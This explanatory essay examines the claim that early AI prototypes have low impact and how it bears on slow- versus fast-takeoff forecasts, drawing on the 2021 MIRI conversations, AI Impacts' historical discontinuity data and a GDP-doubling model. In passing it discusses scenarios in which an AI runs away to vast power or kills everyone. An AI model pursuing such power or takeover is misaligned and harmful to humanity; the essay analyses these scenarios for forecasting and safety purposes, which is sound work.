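# Whether early AI prototypes should be expected to have low impact, and what that means for forecasts of gradual progress

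## What does it mean to say that early AI prototypes will have low impact?

A prototype is the first working system of a new kind, before investment has made it cheap, reliable and widely used. AI forecasters disagree about how much the prototypes of powerful AI will matter. In September 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, described one side of that disagreement on behalf of the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. She said that things do happen for the first time, but on a small scale and in poor prototypes, such as the aeroplane that the Wright brothers flew at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, in 1903. On this view, a great deal of research and investment has gone into them by the time they make a large difference to the world. Christiano had made much the same point earlier that week, writing that innovations seldom have big effects because they start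 small and come to resemble an industry only as they grow.

Impact here means a system's effect on the world, including its effect on economic output, investment, security or science. This is different from ability, because a program can do very well on tests while nobody outside a laboratory has any use for it.

Stated this way, the claim sounds close to common sense. People argue about it so much because Christiano and others use it to support a forecast of what the world will look like just before the most powerful AI arrives.

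### Slow and fast takeoff

General AI (AGI) is AI that can do the range of intellectual work humans do, including scientific research. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly that level to far beyond it and transforms the world. In a later post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave the classic definition of takeoff speed as the time from AGI to superintelligence, but complained that both terms are slippery. She preferred to look at how fast physical technology would improve if AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. Her measure was how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year.

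Gradualism is the view that slightly weaker AI will already have transformed the world before the most powerful AI arrives. Christiano set it out in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds", and tied it to a test of how quickly world output doubles. On the fast-takeoff view, AI may go from modest to overwhelming impact with little transformation in between. The best-known defender of this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI alignment. Yudkowsky allows that earlier systems could have some effect and that some company could profit from them, but he denies that the world has to go through years of AI-driven upheaval before the most powerful AI arrives. In his central scenario, world output grows at about 5 per cent a year, with no boom, until an AI kills everyone.

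Christiano's gradualism, which many writers call "slow takeoff", predicts that AI will matter earlier, nearly the opposite of what that name suggests. If a gradualist and a non-gradualist both expect superintelligence in 2040 (a date chosen only for illustration), the gradualist expects AI to have more impact before then. The gradualist thinks weaker systems will already be driving growth and military power to unprecedented levels in the late 2030s, while the other forecaster thinks 2039 could look fairly ordinary.

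Yudkowsky thought this way of putting it disingenuous. The comparison works only if both forecasters agree on when superintelligence will arrive, and they usually don't, because people who expect a slow takeoff tend to expect AI's large effects to be further from today. Cotra acknowledges in her post that anyone who expects a slower takeoff probably also expects a longer wait for fully automated science. So "slow takeoff" is best taken as a claim that large effects will come before the most powerful AI, without specifying when either will happen.

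A slow takeoff is still fast by ordinary standards. On the slow view that Cotra described, AI improves AI in an accelerating loop, but the loop also has to include making the hardware on which AI runs. This lengthens the process and has visible economic effects before AI can do all of a scientist's work, but the world still goes from automated science to something unrecognisable within years. On the fast view, the loop runs mostly in software and produces vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology hardly changes. Centuries' worth of inventions then follow in months, weeks or days. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose model of AI progress Scott Alexander reviewed in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, considers "slow" a misnomer. In Davidson's model, AI goes from 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly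 superhuman systems within a year after that. Alexander compared this to skiing down Mount Everest, which is a bad idea even though the slope is perfectly continuous.

This separates gradualists, even those who say that prototypes have low impact, from a third group that expects no takeoff. People in this group think that automating research will speed up progress modestly or merely keep it from stalling. Cotra suspects that most people who do not worry about extreme risks from AI belong to this group.

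In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander explained that a slow takeoff would give people time to study AI systems somewhat below human level and to bring governments on board, though many actors would be involved and nobody would be in control. In a fast takeoff, transformative AI might arrive while conventional wisdom still put it thirty years away, so researchers would need to have their safety methods ready in advance, without trial and error. The two camps are closer than their labels suggest, since Christiano, by Alexander's account, gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

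### The conversations of 2021

Alexander traces the dispute to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected an AI revolution to unfold over decades, as the Industrial Revolution had. Christiano's 2018 essay revived some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. In September 2021 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was already debating Yudkowsky in chat channels that MIRI had set up, asked him to respond to that essay. Yudkowsky wrote his objections section by section on 14 September, and Christiano joined him that evening.

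Others joined over the following weeks. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the published series of logs, lists Cotra, Ngo (by then at OpenAI), Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and Rohin Shah of DeepMind among the participants, with Christiano representing the Alignment Research Center. Rob Bensinger, who edited and posted the logs, was also one of the most persistent questioners in them. He raised the matter of prototypes, writing that he was confused about how "innovations are almost always low-impact" fit into the case for slow takeoff. Cotra's three steps were an attempt to clear this up. In the raw logs, speakers often answer a slightly different point from the one just put to them, and they did so many times when discussing prototypes.

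### Three claims in one phrase

"Early prototypes have low impact" can express at least three different claims, and it helps to give each a name.

The crudeness claim is that the first system of a kind is weak compared with its successors. Hardly anyone disputes it. Bensinger granted that the first general AI systems will be poor compared with later ones. Yudkowsky found it very plausible that the first AI with truly general abilities would be weaker than a human. He objected only to what people infer from this. He argued that the developers could give such a system a hundred times as much computing power, and that its initial weakness doesn't imply they would then need five years to make it dangerous.

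The claim that early AI prototypes will have low impact means that the first system will have little effect on the world. A prototype can be crude compared with its successors and still be far more powerful than anything else that exists when it starts running, so its crudeness doesn't show that its impact will be low.

Another claim, which we can call the small-step claim, is that the first general AI will not be much more capable than the AI that came just before it. Bensinger noticed that Christiano's argument, as Cotra had stated it, needed this as an extra premise, and he disagreed with it. He objected mainly to how the premise was justified. If someone had studied GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and concluded that it was doing on a smaller scale what human minds do, Bensinger would have disagreed but understood the reasoning. He could not see how a general rule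 about first versions, drawn from other technologies, could establish the same thing.

Christiano accepts the small-step claim. He thinks future AI will differ from the AI of 2021 mostly in degree, and that familiar kinds of improvement will probably close the gap. He even said that GPT-3, with very little engineering work, could in principle start a runaway process of self-improvement, but that the process would be much slower than humanity's own rise and human civilisation would outpace it. Shah leaned the same way, asking why general AI should not simply be ordinary AI scaled up. Yudkowsky rejects the claim. He expected general AI to require at least one more big insight, and perhaps as many as four.

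In Christiano's gradualist view, "low impact" describes the effect that a new system adds, not the total effect of AI. Cotra told Bensinger that Christiano fully agrees that general AI will have a high impact, but he denies that any single new system will make a sudden difference. Christiano told Yudkowsky that whatever a world-ending system could do, earlier systems could do practically the same. If one AI could run away to vast power in a day, then some system years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have done it first. So on his view, the total effect of AI is already enormous by the time general AI appears, and the first general system adds a modest amount to it.

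### Which event is Kitty Hawk?

Both camps cite the Wright brothers but draw opposite lessons, largely because they disagree about which event in AI corresponds to the first flight.

Christiano thinks that event has already happened, and that the leading prototype was AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and drew the field towards deep learning. Cotra's examples included GPT-1, the 2018 ancestor of GPT-3, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. These systems changed what researchers believed but had little direct effect on the world. In Christiano's view, everything since then corresponds to the decades in which aircraft improved and an industry grew up around them. According to MIRI's index to the conversations, he holds that the technology for general AI essentially existed by the time of GPT-3 and needed steady scaling. General AI would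 then be something like the jet airliner, a late product of a very large industry.

Yudkowsky compares the arrival of general AI to the Wright Flyer's first flight at Kitty Hawk, and earlier AI to trains and ships, which did not fly. In this analogy, flight arrived abruptly with the Flyer. Historians can fit the Flyer into a long history of travel, but he doubts that anyone in 1902 could have used that history to predict it.

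Cotra tried to test this. Yudkowsky had seemed open to the idea that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in brain size, so she asked whether he should also be open to general AI coming from slow, grinding work on existing methods. He replied that she had confused what something is made of with whether it starts something new. The Wright Flyer didn't need unprecedented materials to start something new, he argued, and general AI could likewise use the same components as its predecessors without being a continuation of them.

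Cotra also pointed out that Christiano expects smooth progress in the quantities that large numbers of people are working hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but not in every measure. Almost nobody was competing to increase the height flown, so a sudden jump in height at Kitty Hawk would not contradict his view. The first flight did not change the cost of travelling a mile, so it was not a jump in the kind of quantity he cares about.

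The claim that early prototypes will have low impact therefore implies quite different predictions depending on which systems count as prototypes. If they are systems like AlexNet and GPT-1, the claim mostly describes the past, and the forecast is that AI will then become more useful and attract more money each year until its effects on the economy are very large, all before the most powerful systems exist. Christiano expected coding assistants, for instance, to start out poor, improve in small steps, and speed up programming a great deal well before the end of that process. A fully general AI that appeared while AI was still a minor business would be strong evidence against his view.

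If the claim that early AI prototypes will have low impact refers to the first general AI, it means that someone will switch on a machine that can do scientific research at a human level, and little will come of it for some years. Yudkowsky thinks this is badly wrong. Bensinger also questioned it, asking how anyone could tell that "the AGI Wright Flyer and its first successors" would have little effect. But Christiano was not defending this prediction, because he expects general AI to come late, after weaker systems have already transformed the world, and he thinks it will have no early prototype comparable to the Wright Flyer.

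Some of the argument about prototypes was thus at cross purposes, but a real disagreement remains. Near the end of the exchange, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, described Christiano as thinking that people already have basically all the fundamental insights they need for general AI, and Yudkowsky as thinking that some large ones are still missing. Which of them is right also determines how much anyone can learn from watching AI in the meantime. If AlexNet was an early prototype of general AI, each year of steady progress since 2012 is evidence about how general AI will arrive; otherwise, that progress is mainly evidence about a different technology.

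## Why might the first version of a technology be expected to matter little?

Christiano thinks AI's Kitty Hawk moment has already happened, partly because so many people have worked on AI since then. As the field grows, he becomes more confident that transformative AI will come from a giant industry rather than one bright idea. His essay "Takeoff Speeds" supports this forecast by arguing that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the best version, so it comes first, and that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would change the world almost as much. He thinks this reasoning has worked well for most past technologies, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

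The essay also puts the argument in financial terms, which Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed in September 2021. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano reasoned that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that merely transformed the world, because they would have had six months of enormous profits. The same reasoning applies to military power. A rival who spent less, but sooner, would gain a large military advantage before the leader had a decisive one, and could use it to take what the leader had built.

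The first two steps below are the general beliefs that Christiano gave as the basis for this expectation in a later discussion with Ngo and colleagues. The other two come from his comments on growing fields.

1. Making something valuable usually takes a lot of work.
2. Where the expected returns are large, many people do that work.
3. Once many people have searched a field, they have already found most of the large gains that come cheaply.
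4. So before anyone builds a transformative system, somebody will have built a weaker one that was still well worth having.

Christiano said that the first two beliefs each support his view independently. If valuable things take a lot of work, a small group can't produce one on its own. If there is a valuable breakthrough that takes little work, many other people will have been looking for it, and one of them should have found it, or a cruder form of it, earlier. He called the first belief a strong empirical fact about technology and the second a slightly weaker one about how people behave.

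### How much work, and by how many people?

Yudkowsky agrees that valuable things often take a lot of work, sometimes by 20 or even 200 people, but he thinks core research teams often don't scale well past about 50. If that is right, a very hard project can still fit inside one laboratory, and rivals can't catch up by hiring thousands of people. He also points out that Christiano has to assume, beyond the first step of his argument, that general AI will cost something like $100 billion, that several parties will invest $10 billion first, and that this $10 billion will buy a good part of the benefit.

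Christiano guessed in 2021 that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected the total to reach trillions before the most powerful AI arrived. Anyone trying to leap ahead would then be competing with everything that money had already bought. He thought that even if the total reached only hundreds of billions, it would be hard, though still possible, to pull away from the field.

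In their conversation with Cotra, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to interpret AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Yudkowsky guessed that DeepMind had put perhaps 20 deep-learning researchers on a problem that one to three less impressive researchers had worked on before. He doubted that the smaller team could have come close even with a thousand times the computing power, because its members would not have thought of DeepMind's approach. Christiano expected the number of researchers to support his own view, since a team that is large compared with all previous ones should make large gains. He still counted AlphaFold as weak evidence against his view.

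### What crowding does to a field

Christiano's rule is that a group can make giant improvements in an area if it is big compared with all earlier work there. A small group can also do this by getting lucky or being much smarter than everyone else, but this becomes less likely as the field grows. He explains AlphaGo by the fact that individual programmers had written the best Go programs before a large laboratory took up the problem. Even so, he put the jump at only a few years of progress.

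He acknowledged that the rule has a limit. If spending on AI research went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, he would move towards Yudkowsky's view, because the new money would dwarf everything spent before it. So the argument depends on investment growing early and steadily enough for the field to be crowded before anyone builds the decisive system.

Christiano also conceded that some past breakthroughs don't fit his view well. AlexNet and the transformer, the neural-network design used in the GPT models, each came from a group that was small relative to its field. He thought the transformer was a much smaller gain than AlexNet and expected the gains to keep shrinking, but he accepted that the transformer's results were evidence against his view.

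One firm can still lead a crowded field. Yudkowsky gave the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, which led in 2021 even though rivals were willing to invest billions, and of Intel before it. Shulman, who is closer to Christiano on most of this, agreed that leads are normal. From data on market shares and lead times, he expected the makers of cutting-edge technology to be months to a few years ahead of their followers, often with one clearly dominant firm. The crowded-field argument therefore rules out a lead of decades but not one of six months, which could be decisive if AI goes from human level to vastly superhuman within months.

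Yudkowsky's strangest counterexample was about people. He had heard that Steve Jobs could not find a successor 90 per cent as good as himself, though Apple could have offered almost any sum. Yudkowsky had also spent years writing in the hope of producing more people like himself, and thought he had largely failed. If there are such gaps among billions of humans with nearly identical brains, he argued, there should be larger ones among a much smaller number of AI projects. Shulman thought ordinary statistics explained these gaps, because people who are extreme on several traits at once are extraordinarily rare. Christiano didn't see the connection to AI. He expects progress in a technology to resemble earlier progress in that technology and in others, and there are plenty of examples to look at. I side with Christiano, because nobody can copy Steve Jobs and then improve the copy, as AI developers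 roughly do with earlier systems.

*Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, a more recent defence of fast takeoff, raises a harder problem for the third step. Gradualists say that if some ingredient offers an easy and huge gain, developers will use it early, and something else will then hold back progress. *Foom and doom* replies that they can't say this about every ingredient, because something has to be the real bottleneck. It would have to be an odd bottleneck, one that allows AI to do impressive things that are clearly on the way to general AI, yet keeps it short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. Gradualists can point to computing hardware, which somebody has to manufacture, but then their case depends on AI continuing to need a great deal more of it.

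### Secrets, and whether the Wright brothers had one

A crowded field can still contain a large, easy gain if nobody has noticed it. Yudkowsky calls such gains "secrets", a term he took from the investor Peter Thiel. A secret is an important truth that nobody has discovered yet, or one that gives an edge to the few people who know it. Thiel blames part of the slowdown in physical technology on people no longer believing that secrets exist.

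Yudkowsky complained that "Takeoff Speeds" assumes general AI will arrive in a world without secrets. Nobody in that world could spend $1 billion on the key path to general AI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it, because everyone would already know which path it was and how much it would pay. He had written fiction about such a world, where investors work out the value of fast vaccines and the factories are ready before the pandemic begins, but he concluded from Covid-19 that Earth is not like this.

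He argued that inventors often make their advances in areas with so little investment that no one else is trying the same thing. People spent a great deal on travelling machines before the Wright Flyer, and on military research before the first atomic pile, but hardly any of that money went to those two projects. Companies were investing billions in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team of about 15 people with access to a large company's chips was trying to build the same thing. A trillion dollars could therefore go into AI research while a project that received little of it built the decisive system.

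Christiano found this unlikely for AI. He argued that a technique that helps with general problem-solving should also help with many other uses of machine learning, because "it's all the same stuff", so researchers working on profitable products would come across it. Yudkowsky allowed that Christiano might be right, and that the first path to general AI might even lie in the areas drawing the most commercial interest, but he objected to treating this as the default assumption.

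Bensinger offered two accounts of what the Wright brothers knew. In the one he took to be Yudkowsky's, they had a secret. In the one he took to be Christiano's, many people could see that somebody might build a flying machine, but the Wrights cared about doing it for reasons other than money. They may have learned some engineering facts that nobody else knew, but only because others had correctly judged those facts to be worth little. Christiano's answer was close to the second account. He said the brothers "knew a bit of stuff", but that it generally takes a lot of stuff to make something valuable.

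This makes the Wrights a poor test of Christiano's view. They had some private knowledge, as Yudkowsky says, but it was worth little at first, as Christiano says. To count against Christiano's view, a secret would have to be cheap to exploit, very valuable straight away, and still undiscovered by others in a field where many people are looking.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy suggested checking Thiel's own record. Thiel had been a phenomenal investor, but had also backed many start-ups with grand plans for physical technology. As far as Karnofsky knew in 2021, none had come close to its original vision, though some had made money by doing something far less exciting. Karnofsky couldn't see how to give a sudden AI jump more than a 5 per cent chance without giving the same chance to countless start-ups that sound just as plausible to the people inside them. The record is a useful warning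 that promising secrets rarely turn out to be real. But Bensinger had already noted that undiscovered facts about the physical world can surprise investors even in a perfectly efficient market. Investors' failures with other inventions can't show whether there is such a fact about intelligence.

### Do the predecessors have to make money?

The fourth step is that a weaker version will be valuable. Yudkowsky thinks a version can share most of a design without having most of its effect. An AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not be 95 per cent as intelligent, and even if it were, it need not have 10 per cent of the impact. He asked where to find the earlier company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value, or the cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions.

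But Christiano's claim is about what the predecessor can do, and he has no strong view about how much technology it shares with its successor. Yudkowsky's examples are also about single firms, and one firm can take most of a market that others opened up. He could imagine a company selling superhuman translation for six months before the end, but he didn't think this would change the outcome.

A predecessor can also fail to make money because the law blocks it. Yudkowsky imagined a company whose AI technology could both end the world and power a true self-driving car. In his example, the world ends a few years before regulators would have approved the car. Christiano had thought that if the world could end out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should also appear out of nowhere. He later took Yudkowsky's answer to be that regulation and general sluggishness would block the products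 but not the catastrophe. This removes much of the evidence that could have distinguished their views in advance, because Christiano had been using money as his general measure of an advance's importance.

### A "separate, additional miracle"

Shulman made a different argument, based on probability. He argued that progress in the ideas and technologies people have explored so far, including those of computer science, looks fairly smooth because thousands or millions of people contribute many small gains that average out. He already expected progress to accelerate wildly around the time of general AI, because AI would be speeding up the research and hardware that produce better AI. He thought the fast-takeoff view added a huge algorithmic leap, with no cruder predecessors, just as that acceleration was beginning. He called the leap a "separate, additional miracle" and thought that anyone who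 assumes it should consider their scenario much less probable.

The size of the penalty depends on whether the two events are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that a leap of this size happens in one year out of twenty. If research feedback sets off takeoff at a date unrelated to such leaps, the chance that both fall in the same year is 5 per cent. If only a leap can set off takeoff, the two always coincide. Yudkowsky holds something close to the second view. He thinks the system that ends the world is dangerous because it is the first to reach "the real core of generality", or the first whose improvements lead to further improvements, so the leap itself causes the takeoff.

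Shulman partly allowed for this, saying that AI is disproportionately likely to cross any given milestone during an unusually favourable stretch of progress, such as the move of neural networks onto graphics chips at the time of AlexNet. He still thought that most milestones would fall outside such stretches, and that a leap unprecedented in computer science was unlikely even inside one. His argument is therefore strong against someone who thinks that existing methods will lead to general AI and also expects a sudden leap, but it mostly restates the disagreement about missing insights when used against someone who thinks existing methods will stall.

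### The four-year test

Christiano's essay expresses gradualism as a prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a one-year interval. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, compared with 100 per cent for a one-year doubling. By Christiano's rough figures, the world economy had been growing at 3 to 4 per cent a year since 2010. The test therefore requires a period of growth several times faster than normal before growth becomes several times faster again. The four-year interval must be complete, meaning that it ends before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise any growing economy would pass, because if output doubles in one year, it has also at least doubled over the four years ending with that year.

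AI Impacts, a project that gathers historical evidence for AI forecasts, looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 BC and 3000 BC, and most likely another between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC. Christiano had meant to set the threshold beyond any plausible precedent. He accepted that he had got this wrong, though he was sceptical of the output estimates, which for those millennia are mostly estimates of population.

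Yudkowsky was happy to predict that economic output would not double over four years before it first doubled in one year, if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as a one-year doubling. He saw many independent reasons to expect this. But the same order can also occur without anything so abrupt. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* illustrates this with an economy split into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. AI may improve steadily for years while its part is still too small to noticeably affect total output, and it may be close to taking over by the time the effect is visible.

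Suppose world output starts at 100, of which AI produces 0.1, and the other 99.9 grows at 3 per cent a year. If AI's output triples every year, total output after t years is 99.9 × 1.03ᵗ + 0.1 × 3ᵗ. The table compares this with total output if AI's output quadruples every year.

| Year | Output, AI tripling | Growth in past year | Output, AI quadrupling | Growth in past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
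| 0 | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| 1 | 103 | 3% | 103 | 3% |
| 2 | 107 | 4% | 108 | 4% |
| 3 | 112 | 5% | 116 | 7% |
| 4 | 121 | 8% | 138 | 19% |
| 5 | 140 | 16% | 218 | 58% |
| 6 | 192 | 37% | 529 | 142% |
| 7 | 342 | 78% | 1,761 | 233% |

With tripling, the earliest four-year doubling runs from about year 2.25 to year 6.25, as output goes from 108 to 216. The first one-year doubling begins roughly two months later, at about year 6.43, so this world passes the test. With quadrupling, the first one-year doubling begins at about year 4.56, before the earliest four-year doubling ends at year 4.91, so this world fails. The dividing line is growth of about 3.2 times a year. Starting AI at a smaller share would delay all these dates but wouldn't change the dividing line.

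AI's output grows exponentially at a constant rate in both worlds. Nobody makes a sudden discovery, and every system has a slightly weaker predecessor. The test can therefore fail even when progress is smooth, and it could pass even if a huge leap came the day after a four-year doubling ended. It measures how long the world spends in an AI-driven boom before growth becomes explosive, which matters for preparation but is a separate question from whether prototypes are weak.

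Christiano accepts most of this. The main reply under the post is his, since its writer recalls giving fast takeoff a 30 per cent chance when he wrote the original essay. He used the same simple model, in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour and total output is the sum of the two. If AI's output triples each year, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI produces as much as humans do, because the total then grows from two units to four. AI produced almost nothing four years earlier, so the total has nearly doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. If AI's output quadruples each year, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces only half as much as humans, which is too early for a four-year doubling to have finished.

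Christiano had by then raised his probability of failing the test to 40 or 50 per cent. Almost all of that was for worlds close to the boundary, like the second one in the table. He gave less than 10 per cent to the abrupt kind of scenario that Bensinger had likened to teleportation, and that figure had been falling. He had therefore come to expect a future less like the one Yudkowsky expected, even though his overall probability was now closer to Yudkowsky's.

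He also listed reasons why reality might differ from the model. The main reason takeoff might be slower is complementarity, meaning that humans and AI together produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone. AI then raises output well before it can replace anyone. In one form of this, AI handles short tasks before long ones and leaves the long ones to people. He gave perhaps a 30 per cent chance that this alone would make takeoff clearly slow. Takeoff might also be slower because computers and large training runs need capital, which grows more slowly than the supply of AI labour. It might be faster if AI systems go mostly into AI research, where only a small minority of humans work. Progress would then speed up once AI could do the work of millions of people, long before it could do the work of billions. Another commenter thought complementarity was low enough to ignore, because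 the slow human steps would limit the speed of any joint work.

### Is GDP the right thing to measure?

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called world GDP overrated both for dating the arrival of powerful AI and for judging how fast takeoff is. He was thinking partly of Cotra's definition of transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster. He wanted to forecast the point of no return, after which people can no longer change how AI turns out. That point could come before growth has sped up at all, in which case a forecaster watching GDP would miss it. A commenter suggested watching the share prices of companies like Google instead, since investors may react to AI's prospects before output changes.

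The test is also harder to pass the sooner powerful AI arrives. If the first one-year doubling begins four years from now, the four-year doubling has to start now. After one ordinary year of 3 per cent growth, growth would have to average about 25 per cent a year for the other three. Someone who expects superintelligence soon will therefore almost automatically predict that the test won't be passed, whatever they think about prototypes.

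Large changes in technology can also have little effect on GDP. Suppose AI makes half of the goods in a typical basket ten times cheaper and leaves other prices unchanged. A basket that cost 100 now costs 55, so the same income buys 1.8 times as much. If AI makes that half ten thousand times cheaper instead, the basket costs just over 50, and the same income buys 2 times as much. People could do far more in the second case, but measured output would be only about 10% higher.

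Christiano argued for using GDP on the grounds that output is a good barometer for AI's other effects, including large military advantages. Using GDP also avoids arguments about which achievements matter. Without some measure of value, one side can call any breakthrough important and the other can dismiss it as a hobbyists' niche that nobody was seriously competing in. But in his reply under the post, he conceded that takeoff will probably look fast on some measures of output and slow on others, depending mainly on how one values AI research compared with other mental work. He suggested valuing human mental work equally in every field. He said his original claim would fare better under the values that "alien accountants" might assign if they looked at Earth and priced everything by its long-run worth, and he thought a fast takeoff fairly unlikely on that measure. It would count research that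 has not yet produced anything for sale, which GDP largely misses. But pricing that research requires knowing how AI turns out, which is what the forecasters disagree about.

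## What does the history of technology show about first versions?

Christiano expects AI to develop much as other technologies have, so his case depends partly on how those technologies developed. The main evidence comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020), a search for technologies that suddenly got far ahead of their earlier trends.

### How AI Impacts measured jumps

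The researchers at AI Impacts started with about ninety suggestions. Many came from people answering questions on Facebook and Quora or responding to a bounty, and the researchers found others by searching Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes (AI Impacts, 2019). They then chose something to measure in each case, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, and collected past records of it. About fifty of the suggestions were still unexamined or unfinished when they described the method.

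A discontinuity is a jump in a measured trend, and its size is measured in years of earlier progress. AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress, and large if at least a hundred. A jump is also "robust" if a researcher judged that the new record was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. When earlier records are few or erratic, a jump can be large without being robust.

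AI Impacts calculates that the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was 351 years ahead of the trend set by passenger ships. The record speed for those ships had risen from about 11 knots in 1841 to about 26 knots in 1909, or roughly 0.22 knots a year. In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across at an average of 106 knots, 80 knots faster than the ship record. Ships would have needed about 360 years to gain that much at their earlier rate, and only about ten years had passed since their last record.

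This answer assumes that speed grows by a fixed amount each year. If it grows by a fixed percentage instead, the flight was only about 100 years ahead, based on the same records.

The researchers completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends. They found 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large. One event can cause jumps in several trends, so 63 events caused the 88 jumps. Ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust.

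| Event | Year | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
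| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic | 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

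*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) found that a trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years on average, but that those jumps supplied about 14 per cent of all the progress in the trends. The 14 per cent figure is more useful for judging whether a technology will reach a particular level by a jump or by small steps. Katja Grace, who led the project, concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

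### Jumps without effects, and effects without jumps

Some of the ten events were of very little use at first. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years before a new owner used it to lay cable. The 1858 telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed within about a month. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles high but could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city, and the German army wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians.

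But some very important inventions caused no clear jump. Penicillin did not produce even a ten-year jump in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast. Doctors already had an effective drug, and Grace found that penicillin was probably better mainly because it was much less unpleasant to take. The printing press caused no robust jump in the number of books, but just after it appeared, book production began doubling every 43 years instead of every 104, and the faster growth lasted. AlexNet, Christiano's leading example of a prototype of modern AI, was only a few years ahead of the trend in its image-recognition contest, although that trend covered just two years.

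The size of a jump is therefore a poor guide to how much an invention mattered. AI Impacts also created 0-to-10 scales for how much each event changed the world and how much it revolutionised its sector, but Grace reported no results from them.

The number of jumps the researchers found depended heavily on what they measured. They separated features of a product, such as a ship's size, from measures closer to its purpose, such as how much cotton a gin can clean. They found 73 substantial jumps, 32 of them large, across 16 product features, but only two substantial jumps, neither of them large, across six measures of product performance. This fits Christiano's expectation that progress is smooth in the quantities that many people are working hard to improve. But six trends are very few, and Grace left open whether effort explained the difference.

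### From first version to broad effect

Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the investigation, later argued in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not make enough to save the first patient, and the first laser's spot was too faint to photograph for publication.

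Korzekwa thinks this happens because inventors trying to reach a milestone improve the one or two things it requires and neglect the rest. For example, someone who wants to fly a bomber across an ocean can remove the bombs to gain range. A design that also has to be cheap, reliable and useful is harder to get working, so a competitor with a worse machine will usually reach the milestone first.

Aircraft followed this pattern. The Wright brothers' 1903 machine had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which was also the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Grace calculated that if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But early aircraft flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing was more than 1,600 miles. Engineers improved both speed and range for 16 years without making the crossing any quicker. When an aircraft finally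 had the range, all those gains in speed shortened the crossing at once, which is why the jump was so large. The general airspeed record rose much more smoothly, with only one jump of more than ten years' progress between 1903 and 1976.

Alcock and Brown's flight was a poor first version too. They took the shortest reasonable route in a modified bomber and crash-landed in Ireland. Aircraft were already useful in war by then, but they needed decades more work to become a practical way to cross the Atlantic. Air passengers didn't outnumber sea passengers on the crossing until the late 1950s, over fifty years after the first airplane flight.

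Electric power took about forty years to transform factories. Thomas Edison opened the Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David reported in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and took about two more decades to reach half. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Owners who replaced the engine with one big electric motor gained fairly little. They gained more by giving each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

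The two delays had different causes. Early aircraft could not do the job. Electric motors worked well by 1900, but owners had little reason to scrap serviceable buildings and machinery, so the delay was mostly in diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use after its invention. A forecaster who sees a new technology having little effect needs to know which cause is responsible, because a better machine ends a delay caused by poor performance but may do little to speed diffusion.

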